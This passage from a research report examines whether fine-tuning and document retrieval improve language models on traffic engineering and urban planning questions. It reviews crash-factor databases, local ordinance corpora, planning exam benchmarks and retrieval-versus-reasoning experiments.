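The tuned model's accuracy on a traffic engineering test rose from 24.0% to 34.1%. It stayed at 29.2% on traffic planning and rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% on driving rules, while its score on a general Chinese exam benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.0. The traffic scores are poor, since guessing would get 25% on questions with four options. When Wang and colleagues tuned the model on the raw text instead of the pairs, the engineering score stayed at 24.0%.

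A year earlier, *TrafficSafetyGPT* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a set called TrafficSafety-2K. Despite the name, its listed parts add up to 4,000 pairs. ChatGPT generated 2,000 of them. Another 1,689 come from a US guideline on what police should record about a crash, and only 311 come from the Highway Safety Manual, the main US reference on estimating crashes.

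Because of this mix, a model can learn from the guideline what counts as a van, but can't learn from the set which treatment reduces left-turn crashes. The jurisdiction check also turns up a problem. According to one of the examples that Zheng and colleagues print, people who have a collision while driving for work should report injuries to the Gardaí, the Irish police.

More recent complaints are narrower. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, write that many specialised transport tasks lack large labelled datasets, and they describe retrieval from regulations and technical manuals as a way to supply missing knowledge. *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar shortage for models that interpret traffic scenes, and offers 36,196 videos with questions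 and captions. Neither complaint is about a shortage of documents, and *SafeDriveRAG* (2025), a retrieval system for automated driving, collected about 1,100 of them from Chinese internet sources.

*Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a guide for US practice published in June, describes its training data as a curated corpus of manuals, guidelines and regulations, but the corpus consists of only three federal documents. They are the 11th edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which is the national standard for signs, signals and road markings, and two policy statements on automated vehicles from 2018 and 2020. Chen and colleagues used this corpus to continue the training of six small open models. They capped the training set at 1,000 samples of up to 2,048 tokens, so it held at most 2% as much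 text as Wang and colleagues gathered.

Their cleaning steps are useful for retrieval too. They remove headers, footers and page numbers, standardise the encoding and punctuation, keep titles and clause structure, and store each paragraph as a separate record. They measure the result with a noise filtering rate:

η = (N_total − N_valid) / N_total

N_total is the number of characters before cleaning and N_valid is the number kept. If a file shrinks from 500,000 characters to 450,000, η is 0.10. But a program that mistakenly deletes a table of sign sizes also raises η, so the team still has to compare some cleaned pages with the originals.

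Chen and colleagues score the adapted models by how closely their wording matches reference texts. On BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.1% and Baichuan-7B 9.4%. These scores are weak evidence that the answers are correct because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, changing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning but barely change its BLEU score. A model that gave the flashing yellow arrow a factor of 1.910 where the study found 0.548 would have only a slightly lower BLEU score.

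Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared tuning with searching the same documents, so their results are no reason to prefer tuning over retrieval. A team that starts with retrieval can skip making instruction pairs.

### What a US traffic engineer can search

The CMF Clearinghouse is the best starting point for questions like the left-turn problem, and it has grown quickly. In 2010 it held more than 2,500 crash modification factors for over 700 treatments, according to the FHWA magazine Public Roads (2010). Staats, Souleyrette and colleagues (2026) report in *KYTC Crash Modification Factor Recommendation List Online Tool* that Kentucky's search tool now includes more than 6,000 factors added to the Clearinghouse since the tool's previous version. The Clearinghouse should therefore hold at least 8,500 factors, unless it has removed older entries.

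The CMF Clearinghouse's *Data Download* page offers the whole database as XML, Excel and CSV files, with a dictionary that explains the fields. In 2024 the page listed November 2023 as its last update, so a team should check that its copy includes recent additions. Every factor has its own number and web address, according to FHWA's *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a set of webinar slides. A system can use these to cite the exact entry behind an answer, so that an engineer can open it.

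The Clearinghouse's main limitation is that it accepts only studies that use crash data to measure the effect of a road feature and that state a factor explicitly. Engineers won't find answers there about police enforcement or driver education. FHWA also keeps a "Most Wanted List" of treatments and topics for which the Clearinghouse has no factor. That list is a good source of test questions whose correct answer is that no factor exists.

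The quality of the factors varies too. TxDOT's *CMF Clearinghouse*, guidance from the Texas transport department, explains that the Clearinghouse rates each factor's reliability from one to five stars. TRB's *Crash Modification Factor (CMF) Tool Update*, a project summary from the Transportation Research Board, says that choosing among factors takes considerable time and expertise and that the Clearinghouse has changed how it assigns stars. National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors in the Highway Safety Manual* (2023) comes with a spreadsheet that lists the old star ratings beside those from a newer system. Because the rating systems differ, a team that stores a rating should also record which system it came from.

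When an engineer applies two treatments, their combined effect is uncertain even if the factor for each is reliable. The FHWA webinar polled agencies on how they combine factors, and the methods can give different results. With factors of 0.8 and 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.72, adding the two reductions (20% and 10%) gives 0.70, and counting only the stronger treatment gives 0.80. A system that retrieves both factors correctly still has to choose a method, so the corpus should include guidance on that choice.

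AASHTO, the association of state transport departments, publishes the Highway Safety Manual and lists the first edition, including its 2014 supplement on freeways and ramps, at $594 as a PDF and $743 in paperback. Buying a copy doesn't normally include the right to show passages to other users, so a team that wants to index the manual should ask AASHTO for permission.

Much of what engineers look up in the manual is available for free, though. TxDOT's *HSM Part D* explains that most of the manual's information on treatments is now on the Clearinghouse website, and that the second edition is expected to stop listing individual factors. The main loss for a team that doesn't buy the manual is its method for predicting crashes at a site. In simplified form, the method is:

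predicted crashes = N_base × C × CMF₁ × CMF₂ × …

N_base is the number of crashes a national model predicts for a standard road of that type and traffic volume. C adjusts the prediction to local conditions, and the CMFs adjust it for differences between the site and the standard road. If N_base is 4.0 crashes a year, C is 1.1 and the site has one feature with a CMF of 0.8, the prediction is about 3.5 crashes a year. C differs between jurisdictions, so the manual alone isn't enough to make a prediction for a particular state.

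The manual is also getting old. The first edition dates from 2010. AASHTO expected to publish the second in 2025, but Caltrans still described it as forthcoming in May 2026. A team that buys the first edition now should plan to replace it.

Several other sources are free or partly free:

- FHWA's Proven Safety Countermeasures is a list of recommended treatments and strategies. CMF Clearinghouse notes that the latest update added nine, bringing the total to 28. The list is useful for drawing up a shortlist but too small to serve as a corpus.
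- The MUTCD is free from FHWA as a PDF. According to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Issues New MUTCD Paperback Version*, its standards apply to all streets and highways open to public travel. Many states add a supplement or publish their own version, which the corpus needs as well.
- The Transportation Research Board's TRID database indexes more than a million transport publications and projects. Most records hold an abstract rather than the full text, so TRID is better for finding documents than for answering questions.
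- The National Academies publish many research reports that anyone can download. As the National Academies explain, the Highway Safety Manual itself grew out of a series of such projects. Their 2026 titles include *Strategic Decision Making to Improve Traffic Safety* and a guide to developing CMFs for alternative intersections.

### Crash records and their privacy limits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes three main sets of crash records, all free to download. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System covers every fatal crash on US public roads. The Crash Report Sampling System covers a sample of police-reported crashes of all severities. The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) covers a smaller sample that investigators examine in detail. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) used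 CISS to test whether language models could infer facts that a written account implies but doesn't state.

National totals appear quickly. By 1 December 2026, NHTSA had estimated that road deaths fell 2.5% in the first half of the year, according to Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026* (2026). *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the US transport research group TRIP, puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640. Detailed records come out later than the estimates, so anyone asking about this year's crashes at one intersection usually has to go to the state or city.

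State records often include the police officer's narrative, which can be the most useful part. For example, a coded field may record only that a driver failed to yield, while the narrative may explain that a bus blocked the driver's view. An engineer might then consider moving the bus stop instead of changing the signal.

Narratives can also contain names, addresses, licence plates and descriptions of injuries. Access rules differ between states, and researchers often have to sign an agreement or accept redacted text. Even redacted text may identify someone if the date, intersection and injuries match a local news report. Sending a narrative to an outside company's model also discloses it, which the agreement may forbid. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about unpublished agency documents, such as work-zone guides.

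The safest arrangement is to keep crash narratives out of the shared corpus and use each one only as part of a question to a model that runs on the agency's own computers. The searchable documents can then remain public. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from narratives and uses retrieval to recommend intersection treatments.

Here is how the audit comes out for six questions that an engineer might ask about one intersection:

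| Question | Best source | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How would protected phasing change left-turn crashes? | CMF Clearinghouse | None, if the answer keeps the crash type |
| What may drivers do on a flashing yellow arrow? | MUTCD | The state may have its own version |
| How many crashes should we expect if we change nothing? | Highway Safety Manual | Cost, copyright and the need for local data |
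| What if we apply two treatments together? | CMF Clearinghouse and guidance on combining factors | Methods disagree |
| Why did last year's left-turn crashes happen? | State narratives | Privacy |
| What will a treatment on the Most Wanted List do? | None | No factor exists |

Free documents answer the first two questions directly. Six invented questions can't measure coverage, but the team can act on each row by buying the manual, adding guidance on combining factors, requesting the narratives, or having the system explain that no factor exists.

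### Test questions and current scores

The early transport benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, TransportBench tested models on undergraduate transport engineering problems, and TransportationGames tested the transport knowledge of models that accept both text and images.

*TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores on 837 four-option multiple-choice questions. Of these, 596 use only text, 198 include an image and 43 use three-dimensional scans of a road scene. The models receive no documents, so the text questions are a closed-book test. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the full set, at 88.8%. On the text questions alone, DeepSeek-R1 and the two gpt-oss models also scored above 85%.

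Those figures suggest that current models already know a lot of general transport material, which makes retrieval harder to justify for textbook questions. But accuracy was much lower on hard questions, where DeepSeek-V3.2 fell to 49.6% and Qwen-max to 47.8%. On text questions that require a calculation, Gong and colleagues report accuracy of only 45.6%, apparently averaged across models. They ran each test once. Their selection leans towards small and open models, so the strongest models probably do better.

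Stopping sight distance, one of the topics in the benchmark, shows how a calculation can go wrong. It is the distance a driver needs to see a hazard and stop:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a braking rate of 3.4 metres per second squared, d is 50 + 59 = 109 metres. A model that leaves out the reaction distance would give 59 metres. Supplying the formula may not prevent that error, and Gong and colleagues recommend tools such as calculators for high-risk work.

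A US team also can't simply borrow *TRIP-Evaluate*. Gong and colleagues designed it partly because many existing benchmarks relied on foreign data and rules that didn't fit Chinese practice, and a US team would have the same problem with Chinese data and rules. The multiple-choice format is another limitation, since an engineer who asks how to reduce left-turn crashes doesn't get four options. But each question comes with an explanation that cites the relevant rule or formula, and a team that writes its own test should copy that feature.

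A team may find material for such a test in the online list of transport datasets and benchmarks maintained by Nie, Sun and Ma (*Exploring the Roles of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems*, 2025). Records of what practitioners ask are harder to find, probably because so few systems are in use. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 127 reports on language models in traffic operations. Of these, 97 described offline or simulated tests, one a live pilot, and none a system in sustained routine use.

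The team will therefore probably have to write its own test. A set of 100 questions with reference answers and source passages is enough to start. Most of the questions should come from engineers' own files. Some should have no answer in the corpus, and a few should depend on a condition that is easy to miss, such as which signal a flashing yellow arrow replaced.

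## Finding texts and data on urban planning

The audit gives a different result for urban planning because most planning rules are local. An engineer in any state can look up a crash modification factor in the national database, but a planner who wants to know how close to a fence an owner may build needs that city's rule, which may differ from the next city's.

A homeowner might ask a city's planning desk, "Can I build a small rental cottage behind my house, and how far from the fence must it be?" The answer draws on three kinds of material.

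| Material | Part of the answer | Source | How a system finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning knowledge | Planners call the cottage an *accessory dwelling unit* and the distance a *setback* | Textbooks, exam guides | Text search, or the model's memory |
| Planning law | The setback for such a unit in the lot's zoning district | City or county code, state law | Text search within the right jurisdiction |
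| City data | The district that the lot lies in, and the lot's size | Zoning maps, parcel records | Lookup by address |

A zoning code usually sets rules by district, and a separate map shows which district each lot is in. Without the map, a system can quote the right city's code accurately but still give a homeowner the rule for the wrong district.

Data on existing buildings can't replace the zoning code either. *Zoning in American Cities* (Salazar-Miranda and Talen, 2025) combines parcel boundaries, Microsoft's building outlines and OpenStreetMap's streets to measure how far buildings stand from the street in about 2,450 US places. Many buildings are older than the current code, so these distances don't show what a city allows now.

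### LOCUS, a corpus of US local law

The largest machine-readable collection of US local law is the Local Ordinance Corpus for the United States (LOCUS). In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) explain that local codes are public but scattered across commercial websites designed for reading in a browser, and that no registry shows which site hosts each city's code. They wrote separate download programs for the main sites, which had to handle 15-second waits between requests, blocks on automated visitors and different cities with the same name. They collected files by hand for cities that host their own codes or whose sites restrict PDFs.

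The resulting collection has 9,239 codes with about 7 million pages. A small model that reads page images converted them to text for roughly $0.30 per 1,000 pages, or about $2,100 in total. At that rate, a team could convert one city's code for less than a dollar.

The public release is much smaller than the full collection because Peskoff and colleagues kept only one code per county, the longer of the county's own code and that of its largest city. Counties cover the whole country without overlapping, so researchers can link each code to census data. Choosing the longer code also avoids having to decide which law controls a given question, which can depend on state law and on the subject. Peskoff and colleagues are reserving the other 7,000 or so codes for researchers who sign a release, because AI companies might otherwise train models on them and spoil them for future tests.

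The release covers 2,309 of the 3,144 counties and contains 2,211,516 chunks, or about 960 per code. The full collection covers 9,239 cities and counties, and University of Maryland's *UMD Alumni Bring 2.2 Million Local Laws into the AI Age* (2026) mistakenly gives that figure for the chunks in the release. The counties in the release are home to 94% of Americans, but far fewer live under the codes it contains.

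The LOCUS release considers only the largest city in each county, so it should be missing the code of Evanston, Illinois, which is in the same county as Chicago. If the homeowner lives in Evanston, a search of LOCUS can return a setback rule from Chicago or from the county. Setiawan's small models often repeated the errors in misleading passages like these. LOCUS has a further problem in the Northeast, where towns usually control land use and county codes contain less zoning material.

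#### How the team labelled the text

Each chunk has a *function* label: rule, enforcement, process or context. Rule and enforcement chunks also have a *topic* label, which is buildings, business, nuisance, zoning or other. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, labelled 100,000 sampled chunks, and Peskoff and colleagues trained an even smaller classifier on those labels to label the whole corpus. They also had the larger GPT-5.4 review 108,889 of the labels that seemed hardest, and it agreed with 64,977 of them (60%).

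LocalLaws' *LOCUS-Function*, the published description of the classifier, reports that it assigned the correct function to 88.5% of test passages. It was weakest on process, where two in five of the passages it labelled as process had a different label in the test set. LocalLaws' *LOCUS-Substantive* reports 93.3% accuracy on the simpler question of whether a passage is a rule or enforcement provision at all. The test labels also came from a language model, so these figures measure how closely one model matches another, and a lawyer might agree with fewer of the labels.

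A bigger problem for retrieval is that definitions and procedures have no topic label. If a team searches only chunks labelled "zoning", it misses the definition of an accessory dwelling unit and the steps for requesting a setback exception. The team should filter by jurisdiction instead of topic.

LOCUS also scores each chunk for opacity, meaning how hard it is for an ordinary person to know what the law requires. Undefined terms and dense cross-references raise the score. A retrieval system could also fetch other sections when a chunk scores high, although Peskoff and colleagues did not test that use.

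#### What is missing for retrieval

*LOCUS-v1*, LocalLaws' description of the dataset, lists fields for the state, county, city and type of jurisdiction, but none for the date of the text or the web address of the source. The team also removed the notes on each section's history, which often show when a council last amended the section. A planner therefore can't tell from LOCUS whether a rule is current, or click through to the official text as an engineer can with a factor from the CMF Clearinghouse.

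The licence allows only non-commercial use, but the ordinances themselves are in the public domain. Peskoff and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* for this principle. A consultancy could therefore collect the same ordinances itself, after checking the terms of the site that hosts them.

A planning department that serves one city should index that city's current code instead of LOCUS. LOCUS is more useful for comparing places, for example to see how hundreds of cities define an accessory dwelling unit. Its makers told the University of Maryland in September 2026 that they were updating it.

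### Zoning codes from Municode

Salazar-Miranda and Talen built a narrower corpus in 2023. They downloaded codes from Municode, the largest US repository of municipal codes, and kept the chapters that had a term such as "zoning", "subdivision", "land use" or "streets" in the first five lines. The filter had to be broad because some cities put their zoning rules under headings such as "Streets, Sidewalks, and Public Property". It probably also kept some unrelated chapters, such as those on street repairs. The corpus covers 2,723 places.

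The researchers wanted to find *form-based codes*, which regulate the shape and position of buildings more than their use. They turned each code into a single vector and measured its cosine similarity to the average of 70 known form-based codes. In the fifth of places whose codes scored highest on this measure, buildings stood 0.84 metres closer to the street on average, after adjusting for location, size and the age of the code.

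This corpus would be a poor source for the cottage question because Salazar-Miranda and Talen removed every character that isn't a letter before computing the vectors, so a rule that requires "5 feet" lost its 5. That hardly matters for comparing the general character of two codes, but a retrieval system needs the original files.

They name three limits of the source. Municode is a paid service, so it may leave out smaller and poorer places. New ordinances can take time to appear, and the files don't show when a rule applies to only part of a city.

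*The Costs of Housing Regulation* (Bartik, Gupta and Milo, 2026) turns US zoning documents into structured data by using language models to answer fixed questions about them. The models were right on 96% of yes/no questions, and their numerical answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reference values. An earlier version of the study, from 2024, used zoning codes that cover 63% of the US municipal population. An accuracy of 96% is good enough for national statistics but less reassuring for a single building project. If a project raises 20 yes/no questions and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

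OpenEI's *U.S. Solar Siting Regulation and Zoning Ordinances (2025)* covers only the rules on where developers may build solar installations. Language models helped collect the ordinances. The dataset includes a link to each source document and the boundaries of each jurisdiction, so a planner can check the text and where it applies. A team working on one type of project may find a dataset like this more useful than a national corpus.

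### The audit beside traffic safety

| Audit question | Traffic safety | Urban planning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the material exist? | Yes, much of it in national manuals and one database | Yes, in thousands of separate local codes |
| May the team reuse it? | Federal works yes, the Highway Safety Manual only with permission | Ordinances yes, LOCUS for non-commercial use, textbooks usually only with permission |
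| Can a program read it? | Mostly, and crash factors come as a spreadsheet | After conversion from PDF, with maps handled separately |
| Is it current? | Editions can be years apart | A council can amend its code at any time of year |
| Which jurisdiction does it cover? | Often the whole country, with state variations | One city or county, under state law |
| What share of real questions does it answer? | High for treatments, lower for causes of crashes at one site | Low for questions about a particular lot unless the system also has the map |

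The last row is my own judgement. The jurisdiction row matters most for system design. A traffic system can usually search its whole corpus and check the state afterwards, but a planning system should identify the city or county first and search only the law that applies there.

### Exam and training material from China and Hong Kong

Much of the work on language models in planning comes from China, where researchers have focused on training data and exams. In *PlanGPT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced what they called the first language model specialised for urban planning. They collected more than 4,000 past official plans from provinces, cities, districts and counties, and assembled nearly 50,000 instruction pairs, some of them from general-purpose sets.

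The results are now dated. Tuning a 6-billion-parameter model raised its score on about 3,500 planning questions from 48.8% to 51.2%, while GPT-4 scored 55.3% without tuning. Zhu and colleagues also tested retrieval, and got 52.2% accuracy with their customised search and 48.6% with a plain search. They report no run without retrieval for that test, so it is unclear whether either search helped.

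A year later, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025) wrote in *UrbanPlanBench* that they knew of no ready-made resources for tuning language models on urban planning. They meant instruction pairs, since they point out that planning knowledge already exists in descriptive texts. As in traffic safety, only one kind of material was scarce. PlanGPT had already used instruction pairs, though its makers may not have released them.

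Zheng and colleagues made UrbanPlanText, a set of 31,334 pairs drawn from about 2.7 million words. Past exams from the eight years before 2022 supplied 6,536, and ChatGPT wrote the other 24,798 from seven textbooks. Five planning experts scored a sample of 100 pairs for correctness, and their average scores ranged widely, from 6.2 to 9.6. Only 246 pairs come from the textbook on detailed regulatory plans, the nearest Chinese equivalent to zoning codes.

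Tuning on UrbanPlanText barely changed models' scores on China's 2022 planner qualification exam. Zheng and colleagues tuned ten models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on the exam's three papers. The average score went from 40.7% to 39.7% on planning principles, from 50.2% to 50.1% on professional knowledge, and from 38.3% to 39.1% on management and regulations. They emphasise the gain on regulations, but it is less than one percentage point.

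Models that score well on exams can also answer open questions poorly. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong* (2026) tested 12 models on a building regulation, which is closer to planning law than a textbook is. Proprietary models got about 80–90% of the multiple-choice questions right. On open questions, the kind a homeowner would ask, human experts rated their accuracy at only 50–70%, and most answers had major problems.

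### Retrieval against reasoning on a planning exam

Each exam paper in UrbanPlanBench has 100 questions. Eighty have four options and one right answer. The other 20 have five options, of which two to four are right, so a random guess succeeds 4% of the time. The pass mark is 60 on every paper, and about 10% of human candidates pass each year. Of the 25 models in the main test, only Qwen2-70B passed all three papers, with scores of 62, 71 and 64.

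Zheng and colleagues then tried two ways to improve GPT-4o-mini's score. In the retrieval runs, the model could draw on textbooks and exam questions from earlier years, either as raw text or rewritten as questions and answers. In the reasoning runs, it had no documents but worked through each question step by step, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

| Condition | Principles | Professional knowledge | Management and regulations | Total out of 300 |
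|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, direct answer | 33 | 37 | 37 | 107 |
| Retrieval from raw text | 43 | 64 | 48 | 155 |
| Retrieval from questions and answers | 48 | 62 | 49 | 159 |
| Reasoning with worked examples, no documents | 51 | 63 | 53 | 167 |
| Reasoning without examples, no documents | 45 | 65 | 48 | 158 |

All four methods helped a great deal, and the differences among them, at most 12 questions out of 300, are small enough to be due to chance. The scores are also a little uncertain. In the main test, the same model scored 29, 34 and 30 with no documents. The score of 48 for raw text on regulations also doesn't match the separate results for the two question types, which add up to 44.

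The first row understates what the model could do without documents, so comparing against it exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. GPT-4o-mini got 107 questions right when it had to answer at once, and 158 or 167 when it could reason first. Much of the exam's content was probably already in the model's parameters, and reasoning helped the model recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia facts. Zhu and colleagues similarly observed in 2024 that general models had already seen a good deal of planning text in training, and they attributed the models' poor results to a failure to apply it.

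A fair test of retrieval therefore compares it with the best closed-book prompt. By that standard, retrieval from these documents brought no improvement. The same standard applies to the four-run procedure. If the model will reason in use, it should also reason in the closed-book run. Otherwise the team may attribute to the documents a gain that a better prompt could have produced without them.

Zheng and colleagues did not report a run that combined retrieval and reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the two would work better together. If both methods mainly help the model recall the same facts, the combined score would be close to 160. If the documents supply facts that the model lacks, the score would be higher. They also did not report a run with the right passage in the prompt, so weak search could explain some of the result.

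Including past exam questions in the search base probably improved the results for retrieval. Exams tend to repeat topics, and a similar question from an earlier year, with its answer, helps more than a textbook page. A planner's question about a particular site has no similar past question to draw on. A run with only the textbooks would have shown how much of the gain came from the old questions.

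### Newer models on planning questions

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer small models have more knowledge of planning. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, 3 proprietary and 22 with open weights, on UPBench, a set of 405 planning scenarios with a Chinese and a US version.

| Model | Chinese version | US version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
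| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2 | 91.1 |

These scores aren't comparable with those from UrbanPlanBench. GPT-4o-mini got about 71% on UPBench and 36% on UrbanPlanBench without documents, so UPBench must be easier or marked more generously. But within UPBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini in both versions, and even an open model with 8 billion parameters is about 8 points ahead. Deng and colleagues tested no frontier model, and the strongest current models probably score higher still.

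Gemini's low Chinese score is probably due to a fault in the test. It got 40.7% of the simplest Chinese questions right, while Gemma-2-2B, a far smaller model from the same company, got 87.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap between the English and Chinese versions to training data that is mostly in English. An error in extracting Gemini's answers seems more likely to me.

Their main finding needs similar caution. They sort questions by the level of thinking required and report that models do worse at "understanding" (55.3%) than at "analysing" (81.8%), although analysis is supposed to be harder. But each level also has its own question format. The understanding questions have several correct options, while the analysis questions ask whether a statement is true, which a model can guess correctly half the time. The formats alone could produce this pattern, and models also do poorly on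 UrbanPlanBench questions with several correct options.

Neither version tests the law of an actual US city. The American Institute of Certified Planners doesn't release its exam questions, so Deng and colleagues combined its preparation materials with Chinese exam questions and university courses. When a question depended on a Chinese permit, they replaced the permit with its nearest American equivalent. A score of 86% shows that a model can answer general questions about topics such as site plan approval, but doesn't measure whether it can answer questions about a particular city's requirements, such as Evanston's.

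The results on planning governance suggest that models need documents most for local rules. Models averaged 93.3% on recognising regulatory concepts but 76.3% on applying them. Deng and colleagues report that models invented requirements by mixing rules from different jurisdictions or periods. A planning team can test for this by asking the cottage question about two neighbouring cities with different setbacks and counting how often the system gives one city's rule for the other.

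## Getting text retrieval to help with reasoning

GPT-4o-mini scored no higher on the Chinese planning exam when it could use textbooks than when it reasoned without them. Researchers have seen similar results in mathematics and medicine, though in some set-ups retrieval helped a great deal. Those successes depended mainly on what the corpus contained and how well the system kept useless passages out of the prompt.

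### Why a search that finds facts can fail here

Dense retrieval works for "How far must scaffold planks overlap?" because the answer is in a sentence about overlapping scaffold planks. When a question requires reasoning, the useful passage may be about something the question never mentions. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who can't see a robot's debug messages. The useful document is a configuration file that sets the default logging level to "info", which hides debug messages.

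BRIGHT, a benchmark of about 1,400 questions, tests this kind of search. According to *QReason* (2026), a system has to infer the connection between question and document, which may be a theorem or the logic of a program. For questions from the Stack Exchange forums, the benchmark's makers collected the web pages that good answers linked to, then added pages on the same topic that don't meet the need behind the question (*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, 2026). Dense retrievers score up to 59.0 on BEIR, an older benchmark, but as low as 18.3 on BRIGHT (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, 2026). These scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when useful passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

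The missing information can also be a method. For some of BRIGHT's mathematics questions, the target passage is a solved problem that uses the same theorem. For example, a problem about seating guests can use the same counting argument as a solved problem about colouring tiles, even though the two share almost no nouns.

*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example. The problem asks for the factors of x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 that can't be split further over the integers, and for the sum of their values at x = 1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, factored the expression as (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1), wrongly treated x⁴ + 4 as impossible to factor further, and answered 9. With a search tool, it looked up that step and found x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), which leads to the correct answer, 10. Its query already included the identity's name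 (Sophie Germain), so the model had partly recalled the identity before searching. A search using the problem's own wording would have been less likely to find it.

Irrelevant passages can also reduce accuracy. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave models one useless document along with each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 72.0% with a random document and to 69.8% with one written to resemble the question. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 87.7% to 81.3% with the random document and to 83.2% with the one resembling the question.

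The damage from random passages varies a lot with the set-up. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tested them in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, and GPT-5 lost only half a point on GPQA and nothing on AIME. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.0 point on GPQA in their test and 7.7 in Lee's, probably because the prompts and documents differed.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, offer an explanation for why a few misleading passages can do most of the damage. A language model decides how much each part of its prompt counts through *attention*, a set of weights that add up to 1. For passages of equal length, a simplified version of their formula gives the share of attention on the right passage:

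share = 1 / (1 + F·e^(−Δ_F) + L·e^(−Δ_L))

F is the number of filler passages and L the number of look-alikes, which are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. Each Δ is the right passage's raw attention score minus that type's. Suppose the raw scores are 9 for the right passage, 8 for a look-alike and 1 for a filler passage. With 100 filler passages, the right passage gets 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with look-alikes cuts its share to 21%, and replacing the other 90 cuts it to 3%.

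Accuracy followed a similar curve in their tests with prompts of 128,000 tokens. On one set of factual questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss had occurred by the time look-alikes made up 10% of the distracting text. Removing look-alikes therefore recovers little accuracy unless almost all of them go. The tests covered factual questions and open models, so they are better evidence of how distraction works than of how much accuracy a frontier model would lose. But the search picks passages that resemble the question, so an ordinary retrieval prompt contains almost no filler, and most of its useless chunks will be look-alikes.

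### Fixed retrieval against plain chain of thought

Shakya and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in three setups on 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K and 500 competition problems from MATH-500. In the first, the model reasoned step by step without documents. In the second, fixed retrieval, the system searched once with the problem's text, reranked 200 candidates and put the best five in the prompt before the model reasoned. In the third, adaptive retrieval, the model could call for a search while it reasoned. The corpora were a broad collection of mathematical texts and a set of solved problems.

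| Test | Plain chain of thought | Fixed retrieval | Adaptive retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

Fixed retrieval cost the model about 83 correct answers on GSM8K. The loss on MATH-500 was only nine problems, which could be chance.

The adaptive model did best when it chose not to search. On the MATH-500 problems where it didn't, it got 63.7% right, 19.5 points above plain chain of thought on the whole test. Shakya and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can judge its own knowledge. However, the comparison sets problems that the model picked against all 500, and the model searched much less often on easy ones:

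| MATH-500 level | Problems on which the model searched | Plain chain of thought | Fixed retrieval | Adaptive retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 14.0% | 72.1% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 38.3% | 32.0% | 47.7% |
| 5 (hardest) | 60.4% | 23.9% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

This is a *selection effect*. The problems without a search are easier, so any method would score well on them. A hospital that refers its hardest cases elsewhere will have good survival rates for the same reason.

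The published counts allow a fairer comparison. The model searched on 194 problems and didn't on 306. Shakya and colleagues count 25 problems that retrieval helped and 25 that it hurt. If these are the searched problems whose result differed from plain chain of thought, both methods solved the same number of the 194, about 58. Plain chain of thought solved 221 problems in total, so it must have solved about 163 of the other 306, or 53%. The 63.7% should therefore be compared with 53%, which means selection explains nearly half of the 19.5-point gap.

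The other ten points can't come from retrieved text, because those prompts contained none. They probably come from differences in wording between the two prompts. By the same arithmetic, the whole 6.4-point gain from adaptive retrieval came from problems on which the model never searched.

### CompactDS, a corpus that improved exam scores

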